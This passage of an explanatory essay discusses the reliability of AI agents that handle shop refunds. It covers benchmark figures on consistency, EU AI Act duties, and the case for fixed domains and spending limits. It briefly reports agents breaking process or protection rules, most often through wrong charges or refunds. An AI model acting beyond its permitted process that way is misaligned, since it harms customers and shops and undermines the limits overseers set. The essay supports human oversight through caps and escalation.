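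A shop could therefore limit the domain to the kinds of task an agent always gets right. It would need more evidence first, since 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. To show a rate below 1%, it would need about 300 successes in a row, as with the shuttle. It would also have to check its records for failures, because many failed attempts in the test ended normally after valid actions, with nothing to alert an engineer.

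Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *BizAgentBench* (2026) separates reaching the goal from following the required process and protections. Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements in 64.0% of its 50 runs and broke the process or protection rules in only 2. Most of its failures were unfinished work, which a person can usually finish. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of single runs, but succeeded three times out of three in only 40.0% of cases.

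### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Reliability has improved, but more slowly than accuracy. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of a set of shop tasks on one try and 25% on all eight tries, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Opus 5's 47.5% over 20 tries is much better, although the tasks are different. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and close to zero on the open-ended research tasks.

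The averages combine different trends. Newer models are better at estimating their own chance of success and break rules less often, but they are barely more consistent. Smaller models are often as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the shop's limits are meant to prevent.

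The reliability score is designed to leave out accuracy as far as possible, so an agent that goes from completing half its tasks to completing 80% could have the same score. Its users would still be right to think it had become more dependable.

### Who is responsible under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a *general-purpose AI model* from an *AI system*. A model can do many different tasks but needs other components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. The maker of the model and the builder of the system have different duties, and one company may have both sets of duties.

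Under Article 53, the model's maker must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, including its intended tasks and the uses the maker forbids. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The duties began to apply in August 2025, well before those for high-risk systems.

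Article 55 adds duties for makers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having *systemic risk*. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any Europe-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

None of this obliges the maker to show that the model is reliable at a particular job. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of robustness, but refunding kettles is not a high-risk use. Judging whether people are creditworthy is one of the Act's listed uses. If the shop started using the same agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the agent's purpose, and would take on the provider's duties once they take effect.

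This division makes sense, because only the shop knows which customers and decisions are involved. But it also leaves the shop to prove the reliability of a model whose training data and internal workings it may never see. Article 25 helps a little by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt.

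The shop should use that agreement to get a fixed version of the model and a warning before the maker changes or withdraws it. Otherwise its test results could go out of date even if the shop changed nothing.

### Does broad capability make fixed domains obsolete?

Some researchers want software to become less restrictive. In *Foundational Design Principles and Patterns for Building Robust and Adaptive GenAI-Native Systems*, Vandeputte (2025) imagines services that accept information in any format, cope when some of it is missing and add features when users ask for them. For example, a user might ask a to-do list to show the weather beside each task, and the service would work out how to do it.

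This leads easily to the view that a fixed list of permitted conditions wastes a general model's abilities, since human shop assistants aren't limited to such a list. For example, the refund agent's four reasons don't cover a customer whose house burned down the day before the delivery. A capable model might handle her case kindly and sensibly, but it has to send her to a queue because her reason is outside its domain.

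But shops do give assistants a spending limit. A new assistant is able to refund €5,000, but the shop makes him ask a manager because a mistake would be expensive. The same reasoning applies to the agent, however capable it is. Even Vandeputte would leave the core of a bank's transfer service unchanged. AI agents would look for suspicious payments around it, and the bank could return to the old system if the agents caused trouble.

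Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability unless a model never makes mistakes. This answers another version of the objection, that a capable enough model will also be reliable. For example, two models might each complete 80% of tasks. If one always fails at the same kinds of task, its builder can exclude them from its domain, but restricting the domain won't help much if the other fails at random.

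Rare, serious failures are the hardest to rule out by making a model better on average. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Phil Koopman. Suppose a system fails seriously once in a million requests. The cause could be 100 different faults that each appear once in 100 million requests, or 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. Repairing one fault removes 1% of the risk in the first case but only 0.001% in the second, where engineers could work for years without making much difference. A €100 refund limit caps the loss from every fault that involves a refund, including those nobody has found.

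Bloomfield and Rushby expect better models to have fewer minor failures but not many fewer serious ones. Newer models break rules less often, which is some evidence against this, although tests with a few hundred tasks can't measure failures that happen once in a million requests.

The objection is strongest where a person reviews the output before it has any effect, as when a programmer reads an assistant's suggestions, or where users want variety. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ten ideas every time is consistent but not useful. For an agent that acts alone, the shop can answer the objection by widening the domain as evidence comes in. If staff approve almost every refund between €100 and €200 that the agent passes to them, the shop can test the agent on those amounts and raise the limit.
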